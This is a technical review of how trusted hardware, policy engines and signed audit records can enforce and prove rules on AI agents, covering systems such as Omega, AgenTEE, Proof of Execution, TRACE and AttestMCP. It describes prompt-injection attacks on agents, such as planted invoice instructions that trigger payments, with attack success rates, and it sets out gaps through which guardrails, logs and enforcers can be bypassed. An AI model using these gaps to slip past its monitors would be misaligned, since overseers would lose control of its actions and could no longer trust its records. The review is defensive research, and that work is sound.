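The hardware first measures the monitor at launch. The monitor then measures the firmware and kernel as they load, and the boot continues only if these measurements match reference values stored in the monitor. When a user first connects, Omega and the user go through an exchange like the one between the enforcer and the bank, except that the signed report also covers the GPU's report. They then agree on a shared encryption key.

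Each later request contains a policy and a new challenge. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the request, policy and result, and combines these measurements with the stored measurements of the model and agent. If the company submitted a policy without R2, the final report would show the omission.

Bodea and colleagues verified this protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. Their model lets an attacker read, change and drop any message on the network, and covers any number of users and simultaneous runs. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the requested components, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies agents and models. An attacker with a stolen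 signing key could therefore forge a report. The proof also doesn't cover the policy engine, so it doesn't show that Omega applied R2 correctly.

### Omega's policy language

An Omega policy lists conditions on tool calls and messages between agents. It can restrict which server an agent contacts, which tool it uses, what argument values it passes and how many calls it makes. Omega translates the policy into Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent, and refuses any call that the policy doesn't permit.

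In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and a planted instruction says that guitars must always be bought in pairs. This policy allows only one purchase:

`p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, servers_allowlist) ∧ functionIs("buy_item") ∧ le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)`

The conditions require that the server s is on an approved list, that the tool is buy_item, and that the number of calls to it is at most one. The count has to include the pending call, or the agent could buy a second guitar. The policy doesn't limit what the agent buys, so an attacker could still persuade it to choose a more expensive guitar.

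The paper prints "but_item" inside numCalls, presumably by mistake. In a running policy, that misspelling would disable the limit, because the count for a tool that nobody calls is always zero. The compiler's syntax check wouldn't catch the error.

The language can express a stricter version of R1 if confidential reads have their own tool:

`functionIs("send_message") ∧ (isInList(argVal("to"), inside_addresses) ∨ eq(numCalls("read_confidential"), 0) ∨ userAllows("send_message"))`

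The userAllows condition prompts the user for permission. The count of confidential reads never returns to zero, so the agent needs permission for every outside message after the first such read. Under R1, one approval covers all outside messages until the next read.

For R2, a similar condition could require the user's approval for any payment above 10,000. Omega would request approval at the time of payment, so it wouldn't need to check whether an approval was less than ten minutes old. However, userAllows takes only the name of the tool, and the paper doesn't describe what the user sees. If the request left out the payee and amount, the user could approve the wrong payment. The language also can't add up earlier payments, so the only way to stop the agent from splitting a payment would be to limit the number of payments.

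Omega logs each agent's model requests, tool calls, policy decisions and results. It encrypts the entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, so it can detect if the host alters an entry or restores an old copy of the log. Omega returns each result with the relevant part of the log. It writes entries in batches, so the host could presumably erase the most recent ones by switching off the machine at the right moment.

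### What the Omega prototype achieved

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on a modified version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote their own attacks and replaced the tools with stand-ins that reported any harmful call. The table shows average results over ten runs with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

| Attack | How the policy responds | Success without policy | Success with policy |
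|---|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an attacker | Permits only listed recipients or resources | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | Limits the number of calls | 90% | 0% |
| Read a forbidden file | Permits only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | Refuses tools that the policy doesn't mention | 99.5% | 0% |
| Increase a payment | Asks the user | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

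These results show that the engine blocks the calls its policies forbid when a real model proposes them. They provide little evidence about other attacks, because the researchers wrote each policy to forbid exactly what the corresponding attack needed. The last result also depends on the user noticing that a $125 transfer has become $1,125.

The policies helped agents recover from attacks. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts without a planted instruction and 71.2 per cent with one. Enforcing the policy raised the second figure to 81 per cent, because the model could try again after Omega refused a call. For a much smaller DeepSeek model, the three figures were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 per cent. The researchers didn't test the policies on harmless prompts, so it is unknown how often they wrongly block a call.

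Sharing one machine saved considerable time and memory. A new agent started in about 0.1 seconds. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Omega took 5 to 20 per cent less time per step than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. It took 7 per cent more time than ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent more than containers, neither of which protects the agent from the host. Each policy check added about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a model request.

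Omega used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed. In a scheduling simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, the 99th-percentile delay before an agent started was about 20 times lower with Omega than with separate machines.

The prototype doesn't use the privilege levels, which are the most important part of the design for protecting the enforcer, and Bodea and colleagues also ran their tests without the measured boot. They timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time. They report no test of whether a compromised agent could get past the barrier between levels.

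### AgenTEE's separate realms

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, propose a different arrangement for phones and other personal devices. One company might supply the agent's code and prompts, another the model, and a bank the application that makes payments. These companies don't trust each other or the device's operating system. AgenTEE puts each component in its own realm, the confidential virtual machine of Arm's CCA technology:

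1. The device loads a publicly available software image into each realm.
2. Each realm connects to the company that owns the component and sends a signed attestation token.
3. The company checks the token and then sends its private material, such as the model's weights or the agent's prompts.
4. The realms attest to each other and set up shared memory that the operating system and hypervisor can't read.

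The agent and the payment application run in different realms, so a compromised agent can't read or alter the application's memory. The trusted computing base also excludes the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines of code. Realms rely instead on a firmware component with about 27,000 lines.

The launch measurement covers only the public image, so the image would have to hash and report any policy sent in step 3, just as an enforcer does with rules it reads from a disk.

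When Abdollahi and colleagues built AgenTEE, no hardware with native CCA support was on sale, so they used OpenCCA, a research prototype of the technology, on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small single-board computer. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models. The table gives the median query time in seconds and the overhead of AgenTEE over ordinary processes.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Overhead |
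|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.9% |

The paper reports 4.08 per cent for the last row, which doesn't match the times it lists, but every figure is below its claimed limit of 5.15 per cent. Between half and three quarters of the extra time comes from using virtual machines, and the rest from making them confidential.

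These figures cover only queries from the agent to the model, not third-party applications or tool calls, so they don't measure the overhead of a complete agent. Slow inference could also make fixed overhead look negligible, because a one-second delay hardly matters when an answer takes five minutes but would matter on a phone that answered in two seconds.

AgenTEE has no component that decides which actions are allowed. If a planted instruction made the accounts agent ask the banking application for a payment of 50,000, the request would travel intact through protected memory between two correctly attested realms, and the payment would go out. Forough and colleagues point out more generally that a TEE can hide an agent's data from the machine's operator but can't stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking that data through its own tool calls.

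A developer could add an enforcer in another realm. The banking application would share memory only with the enforcer, which would apply R2 and pass on permitted payments. R1 would be harder to enforce, because the agent could send data out through its realm's own network connection without going through the enforcer. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't build or test such a system.

### Omega and AgenTEE compared

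| | Omega | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|
| Intended setting | Cloud servers | Personal devices |
| Adversary | The cloud operator, other agents in the same machine, and outsiders who plant instructions | The device's operating system and hypervisor, and the suppliers of other components |
| Isolation between components | Privilege levels and page tables in one virtual machine | A separate realm for each component |
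| Policy on actions | Rules for tool calls and messages between agents | None |
| Attacks excluded | Physical attacks, side channels and denial of service | Physical attacks and side channels |
| Missing from the prototype | Privilege levels and measured boot | Native CCA hardware |

The choice of isolation depends partly on the hardware. Forough and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine with its own key, so virtual machines can't share confidential memory without hardware changes. Agents that exchange a lot of data therefore work faster inside one virtual machine. CCA allows sharing between realms. AgenTEE uses a design called CAEC, which needed up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting data and passing it through ordinary memory. When two realms shared one language model, total memory use fell by 16.6 to 28.3 per cent.

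AgenTEE's stronger separation would suit an enforcer better, since a fault in one realm's kernel doesn't expose another realm. But Omega is closer to a complete enforcement system because it controls the agent's network access and checks its calls.

Excluding physical attacks weakens AgenTEE more, because Abdollahi and colleagues want to protect model weights and prompts on devices that malicious users may control. Excluding side channels is a serious problem for Omega because its main adversary, the cloud operator, could run an attack such as SKYFALL.

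Omega's threat model also excludes components that are compromised after passing attestation. If an attacker took over an approved tool server, Omega would keep sending it permitted calls.

### From confidential inference to agents

Most research on language models in TEEs concerns inference, in which a user sends a prompt and the model returns an answer. Forough and colleagues examine how much of this research applies to agents. Methods that hide prompts and model weights from the operator carry over well, because an agent queries its model in much the same way. But methods for protecting a single exchange don't address the agent's long-term memory, tool calls or messages to other agents.

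Encrypted traffic reveals more when it comes from an agent. The host can see which services the agent contacts, how often, and in what order. A burst of connections from the accounts agent to the payment service might reveal that the company is settling its debts, even though the host can't read the payments.

The survey rates systems against nine security goals. The table shows its ratings for Omega, CAEC and TEECHAT, which runs a chatbot in a confidential virtual machine.

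| Goal | TEECHAT | Omega | CAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inputs confidential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the model confidential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run the intended code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep memory confidential | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Protect tool calls from tampering and apply the policy to them | No | Yes | No |
| Verify who sent a message | No | Yes | Partly |
| Record where data and results came from | No | Partly | Partly |
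| Reject old or replayed information | No | Partly | Partly |
| Resist side channels | Partly | Partly | No |

Omega covers the most goals of the seven systems in the survey's full comparison. AttestMCP, another of the seven, adds attestation to the protocol between agents and tools. The survey omits AgenTEE, which all three of the survey's authors helped write.

The ratings describe what each paper proposes, and a "yes" doesn't mean anyone tested the protection. Omega gets full marks for running the intended code, even though its prototype lacked the privilege levels and measured boot. It also gets partial credit for resisting side channels, although Bodea and colleagues explicitly exclude them. Bodea and colleagues left impersonation of tool servers out of Omega's MCPSecBench tests because they consider it impossible by design, but the survey states that those tests showed how easily attackers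 can impersonate tool servers without attestation.

These errors make Omega look more mature than it is, so they don't undermine the survey's main conclusion that no established framework yet protects an agent end to end. Forough and colleagues consider several of the hardware components ready for limited use, but find that nobody has combined them into a system suitable for general production. Long-term memory is one gap. Omega can encrypt an agent's saved state, but the survey found no deployed framework that protects the searchable databases where many agents store documents and past conversations.

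Delegation also limits what attestation can show. Suppose the accounts agent asks a second agent to arrange a payment, and that agent calls a payment tool, with each of the three in a different TEE. Each can attest to its own code, but current TEEs have no built-in way to combine these reports into evidence about the whole chain. Even a combined report would show only which code ran at each step. The second agent could still have misread the request and paid the wrong supplier.

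## Proving to outsiders that a policy was applied

The bank checks an attestation report before it releases the payment credential. An auditor who visits the company months later asks about the past instead, for example whether R2 applied to a payment of 12,000 in March. The auditor could doubt any of three claims:

- The company had loaded the approved enforcer, with R2 in its policy.
- That enforcer processed this particular payment order.
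- The payment in the record is the one that took place.

Attestation by itself shows only that the genuine enforcer was loaded. The order may still have bypassed the enforcer, or the payment service may have sent the money elsewhere after the enforcer correctly approved the order. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) likewise separates evidence about the hardware and the software image from evidence about how the program behaves while it runs.

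### Binding a response to the guardrail that checked it

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to show that a known program processed a particular response. They consider a developer who offers an agent as an online service and claims to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, tool calls or responses. Users can't tell whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent for them to check.

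Their system puts the guardrail in a public wrapper and keeps the agent private:

1. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. A user sends a message x, and the agent produces a response r.
4. The wrapper computes Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs a report containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
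5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the wrapper's public source code, and recomputes the hash.

If everything matches, the public wrapper produced this response to this message, so the guardrail ran. The developer can't reuse the report for a different response, because the hash would differ.

Jin and colleagues built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Users have to trust AWS to measure the wrapper correctly, so the proof protects them from a dishonest developer but not from a dishonest cloud provider.

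The researchers then changed a line of the guardrail's code, and in all 10 trials the measurement did not match. Verification also rejected all 100 reports with an altered byte and all 100 altered responses. These tests show that the software performs its checks, but they provide little evidence of how well the system resists attackers who leave the code, the report and the response unchanged.

Generating responses and running guardrails took 25 to 38 per cent longer in the enclave than outside it. The paper reports an average of 34 per cent, which matches the average of the two measurements on one of its datasets, but all four measurements average 30 per cent. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and verifying one took about 5, which hardly matters for a chatbot that takes two or three seconds to reply.

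The paper also reports an 18.5-fold increase in price, but it compares an enclave on an m5.xlarge server, at $0.192 an hour, with a t3.micro, a very small server at $0.0104 an hour. The enclave needs more memory because its whole operating system and software have to fit in memory. But a company that already runs its agent on a large server would not pay 18.5 times as much. Finding the price of the TEE alone would require comparing machines of the same size.

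### What the guardrail misses

A proof that a guardrail ran is worth only as much as the guardrail. One of those that Jin and colleagues tested was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. It detected 54 per cent of the unsafe examples (its recall), and 59 per cent of the examples it flagged were really unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

`F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56`

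At this recall, the guardrail would let through 46 of every 100 unsafe texts, and each of those could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

The guardrail could perform worse than this average against a malicious developer, because it is public and the developer can try different wordings until a harmful one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof, and warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

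A valid proof would mean more if the wrapper included an enforcer for R2, since R2 has an exact answer for every payment. But the wrapper would also have to hash each payment order, because the signed hash covers only the user's message and the agent's response.

The private agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other material that can't be executed.

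Their demonstration also departs from the main design by letting the agent decide when to request a report and by leaving the user's message out of the hash. Someone could therefore present a signed "Yes, that's safe" as the answer to a different question.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, extend the evidence from one response to a whole run. They represent a run as a triple (C, T, R):

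- The contract C states who the agent acts for, what kinds of action it may take, which policy applies, and when the authority expires.
- The trace T contains a signed event for each decision and action, with hashes that link each event to the one before.
- The replay context R contains what somebody would need to reconstruct the run, such as the versions of the model and tools, random seeds, and copies of outside inputs.

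For the accounts agent, R would include the invoice that led to a payment.

The design separates the planner, which proposes actions, from a gateway that allows or refuses them, an effector that carries them out, and a recorder. A validator then checks that the data is well formed and that five invariants hold:

1. The run begins with a signed authorisation under a contract that is in force.
2. Before every action with an outside effect, the gateway signed a decision allowing that kind of action.
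3. No recorded effect follows from a refused action.
4. The signatures, hashes and order of events are consistent.
5. The inputs that each event declares match the replay context.

These checks establish that the gateway allowed the payment, but not that R2 did. If a bug made the gateway accept an approval that was eleven minutes old, the gateway would still sign its decision and the run would pass all five checks. An auditor could find the mistake by evaluating R2 on the trace, provided the trace and captured inputs include the amounts and approval times.

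Rhodes and Kang prove a soundness theorem about an attacker who wants the validator to accept a run in which, for example, an unauthorised action took place. In simplified form, the attacker's chance of success is at most:

`P(forged signature) + P(hash collision) + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock`

The first two terms are negligible if the cryptography is sound. The other three are the probabilities that an effect never entered the trace, that an action depended on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or recorder's signing keys.

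Nobody has measured the three ε terms, so the theorem does not give an overall probability. If ε_trace were 0.01, the bound would be at least 1 per cent, however strong the cryptography. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that, once they have chosen the assumptions, the proof essentially adds up the ways to fail. The proof is useful because it lists those ways explicitly.

They also show how a company could control ε_trace by letting only the effector hold credentials for outside actions and having it wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgment before each one. Every payment would then have a record, but a crash after the acknowledgment could leave a record of a payment that never happened.

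The researchers simulated each type of attack 10,000 times by bypassing the gateway or altering traces, and the validator rejected every attempt, which they note follows from the design. Their prototype, running on a single computer, added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, and a trace of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes after compression. Captured inputs take additional space and could be 10 to 100 times larger for agents that read long documents.

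Proof of Execution doesn't require a TEE. A company that holds the recorder's key on an ordinary server can write a false history and sign it.

### TRACE

TRACE moves the signing key into trusted hardware. *TRACE v0.1* defines a single signed record, using an existing format for attestation claims called EAT. Apart from the format version and the time of issue, the example record has these fields:

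| Field | Contents | Standard it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| runtime | Type of TEE and the measurement | |
| policy | Hash and version of the policy, and whether the software enforced it | |
| data_class | Sensitivity of the data | |
| tool_transcript | Hash of the tool calls and their number | MCP or A2A |
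| build_provenance | How somebody built the software | SLSA |
| appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the evidence | EAR |
| transparency | Link to an entry in a public register | SCITT |
| cnf | Public key for checking signatures | |

The record contains hashes of the tool calls and the policy, not the originals. An auditor who wants to know the payee and amount, or to read the policy, has to get the transcript or the policy from the company, and can then use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

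*TRACE v0.1* describes every field as independently verifiable, but this is doubtful for the hash of the model's weights. The example names a Claude model, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an outsider has nothing to compute the hash from.

The cMCP gateway produces TRACE records. According to its documentation (*cMCP*), the gateway runs in a TEE and includes the hash of its Cedar policy in the attestation report at startup. It then evaluates each tool call and adds the call and decision to a log whose entries are linked by hashes. By default, it signs one record per session.

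A correct policy hash doesn't show that the gateway blocked anything. In cMCP's advisory mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but still forwards them. In silent mode, it forwards them without logging them. The auditor therefore has to check the hash, the enforcement mode and the platform type. The platform type matters because cMCP can run without a TEE for testing.

In its launch announcement, OPAQUE (2026) claimed that an enterprise could now "prove what its AI actually did". *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer (Siddique, 2026), describes a narrower capability. A TRACE record currently shows which tools the agent called through the gateway, how the policy decided each call, and which policy was loaded. Attesting the tool server's side is left to a later phase, so if a payment service received an order to pay one supplier and paid another, the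 record would still show the original order.

TRACE is still a draft, and its developers warn of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, as joint developers. OPAQUE contributed the specification, and the foundation announced in August 2026 that it would provide neutral governance. The foundation also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition. The nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks indicate interest, but automated installations can inflate download counts. These counts also don't show how many companies produce records or how many outsiders check them.

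### Certificates for tool servers

AttestMCP addresses the server's end of the tool call. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, point out that an MCP server declares its own capabilities and the client has no way to check them. They propose that certificate authorities sign a certificate listing each server's identity and capabilities. Companies such as Anthropic could operate these authorities. Commercial servers would have to prove control of their internet domain, and open-source servers of their package registry account.

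The certificate identifies the server and what it may do but, unlike a TEE's attestation, contains no measurement of the server's code. The operator of a certified payment server could therefore change the program after certification and keep the certificate.

AttestMCP also adds a timestamp, a random number and an authentication code to each message, so a client can reject altered and repeated messages. The code, an HMAC, uses a secret key that both sides share. The client can use it to verify that the message came from the server, but an auditor can't, because the client could have computed the same code itself. An outsider would need a digital signature made with a key that only the server holds.

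In tests on 847 attack scenarios with models from 2024, AttestMCP reduced the success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. Part of this comes from restricting the flow of data between servers, which has a cost:

| Flow of data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must agree | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot say that AttestMCP asks the user by default before allowing data to flow between servers. But the 8.7 per cent success rate they report for attacks that spread between servers is the same as the rate when all such flow is forbidden. The overall attack success rate of 12.4 per cent may therefore reflect a stricter setting than the default, with fewer completed tasks.

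*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar system that also limits the agent to a fixed list of tools on each server. Metere states that the system can't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within those tools.

### A complete record of a harmful payment

Suppose instructions planted in an invoice make the accounts agent pay 9,000 to an attacker, and R2 permits the payment. The company has installed all four systems, nobody has tampered with them, and the records are complete.

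| System | Evidence about the payment | Help in finding the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A valid report that the guardrail checked the reply "Invoice paid" | Little, because the report covers only the conversation |
| Proof of Execution | A valid trace with a signed decision to allow the payment | The captured inputs include the invoice with the planted instructions |
| TRACE | A valid record with the approved policy's hash | Confirms that the company's transcript is genuine |
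| AttestMCP | A valid certificate for the payment server | Rules out an impostor server |

All the evidence is valid even though the money is gone. Rhodes and Kang warn that if a contract authorises harmful actions, a harmful run can still be valid. AttestMCP might have asked a user for approval before data from the invoice reached the payment server, but the user would normally agree because paying invoices requires sending that data.

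The records still help settle who is responsible. The company can show that it hadn't switched R2 off, and the bank can't blame a forged approval. The remaining dispute is whether R2 was adequate and whether the company should have verified the supplier's account. A valid signature has no bearing on either question, and a company could mislead a customer by presenting one as evidence that it had been careful.

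Proof of Execution gives an investigator the most information because it keeps the inputs. Replaying the run would reproduce the payment but wouldn't reveal that the invoice was fraudulent, since the replay uses the same invoice.

### Actions missing from the record

One authentic record is enough to prove that the agent sent a message. Proving that it sent no outside message after reading payroll data requires showing that the records are complete, which is much harder.

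Linking log entries by hashes exposes some omissions. If the company deletes the fourth of ten entries, the fifth no longer matches the entry before it, but if it deletes the last three, the remaining seven still form a valid chain. TRACE records the number of calls, and cMCP signs the log's length and final hash, so an auditor who has the signed record can detect that the end is missing. Omega uses a trusted counter for a similar purpose.

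The company could also withhold the record of an entire session. A public log would help an auditor detect this if it accepted records promptly and the auditor could tell how many sessions there should be. Siddique wrote in July 2026 that work on entering each cMCP record in a public log was still under way.

None of these methods detects an action that never reached the recorder. When month_end.py sends the payroll file to an outside server, cMCP's log contains only a permitted call to run_script. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires its toolkit to capture every event relevant to governance and link them with hashes. The hashes can reveal later changes to captured events, but they don't show that the toolkit captured every relevant event.

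Payments are easier to check than messages because the bank keeps its own list of them. If only the enforcer holds the payment credential, every payment on the bank's list should match a record, and an unmatched payment means that either a record was withheld or there is another route to the account. The comparison also tests whether the recorded payments took place. No equivalent list exists for everything that leaves the company's network, so an outsider can verify R2 with much more confidence than R1.

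### Who checks the records

Software can verify a Proof-of-Guardrail report almost instantly, but the user must also know which measurement to expect and whether the guardrail works well. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the judgment of a community of researchers and testers.

Relying on someone else's verdict can reintroduce the trust that the evidence was meant to replace. In Proof of Execution, a run that passes the checks receives a certificate signed with the gateway's own key. An auditor who accepts the certificate without examining the trace is relying on the company's gateway to certify itself. TRACE's appraisal field names an outside verifier, so the auditor has to decide whether that verifier is independent. Siddique proposes that the format stay open while commercial authorities vouch for records, but concedes that this could concentrate power in a few companies.

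Confidentiality also limits outside checking. The inputs that make a Proof of Execution trace useful may include payroll records, which the company can't simply hand to the bank. Rhodes and Kang leave to future work a version that would prove a run valid without revealing the trace.

Regulators are one possible audience. *cMCP* links its records of individual decisions to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format intended to meet the Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems record events automatically. Both rely on the developers' own readings of the law. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and without them a company could alter an entry and recompute every later hash.

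Automated checks could find some problems at scale. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signed records of agent conversations that would help reviewers detect unauthorised tool calls and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Simpler checks could compare the dates within a record. In TRACE's example record, the time of issue converts to 23 June 2025, but the link to the public register is dated 23 June 2026. The discrepancy is harmless in an illustration, but a verifier that checked only the signature would miss it in a real record.

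## Whether attestation and verification together guarantee compliance

Authentic records of past payments don't assure the bank that future payments will obey R2. A proof about the enforcer doesn't show that the company runs it, and an attestation report identifies the measured code without showing what it does. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes combining the two by tying an audit to the hash of the audited code. Anyone who receives an attestation report containing that hash can then rely on the audit too.

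Joined like this, they support an argument with six premises:

1. The formal policy says what its authors meant.
2. The model that somebody checked matches the enforcer's code.
3. The measured binary came from that code.
4. Every relevant effect passes through the enforcer.
5. The hardware protects the enforcer and its signing keys.
6. The policy and the attestation are current.

If all six premises are true, no action violates the policy. This follows only if premises 1 and 2 are read strictly. The check in premise 2 must cover runs of every length. Premise 1 must also cover the facts the policy relies on, such as which addresses are outside the company, because a correct enforcer with a wrong directory can still let payroll data out.

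Even if the bank gave each of the six premises a probability of 0.95, the probability that all were true would be about 0.74 if they were independent, and could be as low as 0.70 if they were not. If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a violation, but a violation may still not happen. For R2 the bank can get good support for every premise, but for R1 the support for premise 4 is much weaker.

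### What the authors meant

No proof can establish premise 1, because people's intentions are not part of the mathematics. Labelled example runs and comparisons like MANTRA's can expose some misreadings, but not all.

A company can avoid the problem by claiming only that no payment breaks the formula. That claim does not depend on any assumption about intentions, and the bank can read the formula for R2 and decide whether it is the rule it wants. This is harder with a long policy, but a reader can judge short properties of the whole policy without understanding how all its rules interact. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of this kind for Tether's policy.

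*AI Identity* (2026) objects more broadly that a TEE executes whatever code it is given, and that attestation doesn't show that the agent's intent was legitimate. That is true, but R2 holds regardless of the agent's intent. The objection matters for policies about intent, such as a ban on fraudulent payments.

### From the model to the code

Developers often check a model that they wrote separately from the program. A model of R1's enforcer might clear the approval bit at every confidential read while the deployed program fails to. The model checker would miss this error because it examines only the model.

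The best answer is to verify the program itself. In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues did this for all the software on a machine, proving that every instruction it executes adheres to an abstract specification of the application. They used cryptography and secure hardware to let remote users rely on the result. This is nearly the strongest form of the six-premise argument, although it still depends on the specification and the hardware. Tether goes part of the way by running the same policy definition that its proofs are about.

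When full verification takes too much work, developers can record the enforcer's decisions and check whether the formal model permits each one. This finds mismatches only in the runs they record.

The checker could also be wrong. In *TLA+ Validation Test Suite Now Available*, Kuppe (2025) announced a suite that generates test cases for the model checker TLC, to support TLC's use under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Such tests are useful but give weaker assurance than a proof assistant, where a small kernel checks every step of the proof.

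### From the code to the measured binary

Attestation identifies a binary, not the source code that people review. *Dstack* (2025), which describes a framework for confidential containers, points out that attestation can't show whether a binary matches its claimed source. A dishonest developer could publish one program and deploy another, or an attacker could alter the program during the build.

The traditional solution is to rebuild the program and compare measurements. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tried to do so for 115 TEE deployments, drawn from a public list of SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces.

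| Result | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Provided both source code and a reference measurement or binary | 27 |
| Compiled without help from the developers | 25 |
| Gave the expected measurement using public documentation alone | 7 |
| Gave it only with private information from the developers | 3 |

The other 105, or 91 per cent, were not reproducible. Most failed because outsiders had no source code to build or nothing to compare the result with, so the figure reflects developers' priorities more than technical difficulty. In interviews, 10 of 12 SGX developers said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

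Reproducing a build is also technically difficult. Compilers embed timestamps and file paths, file systems list their contents in different orders, and some enclaves contain secrets that an outsider can't reproduce. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes the standard build process for AWS Nitro Enclaves as generally not reproducible. Its remedy is to identify every dependency by its hash and use tools that always produce the same output. A company could reasonably do this for a small enforcer, which is the only program the bank needs to be reproducible.

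An attested build avoids the comparison. A builder inside a TEE receives the source code, compiles it and issues a signed report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) defines the contents of the report as:

`(hash of source code, hash of build configuration, measurement of binary)`

Without seeing the source code, the bank can match the third item to the enforcer's attestation report and the first to the code that an auditor examined. Somebody also has to examine the configuration, because a build option could leave out R2.

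The builder now needs to be trustworthy, so *Attestable Audit* requires it either to be open source and reproducible or to have public binaries. *Kettle* (2026) publishes a reproducible image of its builder with each release. For private source code, it uses two reports. The first lets the code's owner check the builder and open a secure channel to it before sending anything, and the second covers the finished build. One reproducible builder can therefore replace a reproducible build of every enforcer. However, an attacker who could forge reports from that hardware would undermine both premises 3 and 5.

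Even a reproducible binary can be wrong. If a compiler inserts a back door, everyone who rebuilds the enforcer with that compiler gets the same back door and the same measurement. A verified compiler addresses accidental compiler faults through a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source does. CompCert, the best-known example, compiles C, but its proof stops at assembly language, so the tools that turn assembly into a binary remain in the trusted computing base. Alternatively, developers can prove properties of the low-level code directly, as Hawblitzel and colleagues did, so that they do not need to trust the compiler.

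### Bypass and broken hardware

For R2, support for premise 4 comes mostly from the attested enforcer holding the payment credential. R1 has no such checkpoint, so the company has to rely on network rules and a complete list of tools. Even for R2, premise 4 depends on premise 5, because an attacker who breaks the hardware could extract the credential. Patched firmware and a guarded data centre reduce the risk from known attacks, but they can't rule out new ones.

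### Keeping the policy current

Even with a fresh challenge, a successful attestation check is evidence only of how the system started, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Researchers have long argued that attestation should also cover a running program's behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reviews this work and proposes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This gives more recent evidence than a launch measurement, but only about the actions AEGIS observes, so it also depends on premise 4.

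The policy can also go out of date while the enforcer works correctly. Suppose the company lowers R2's threshold from 10,000 to 5,000, but the host blocks the update. The enforcer keeps allowing payments of 8,000 without approval, and nothing in its memory shows that the rule has changed.

The company can limit this by giving the policy an expiry time. At least every E seconds, the enforcer sends a fresh challenge to the policy's issuer and receives a signed statement of the current version. If no valid answer arrives in time, the enforcer stops all actions. If agents take λ actions per second, the number of actions under an old policy is at most about:

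`N = λ × E`

Network delays add slightly to this. A shorter E reduces the exposure but makes the agents more dependent on a working connection.

### How Ethical Hyper-Velocity combines the parts

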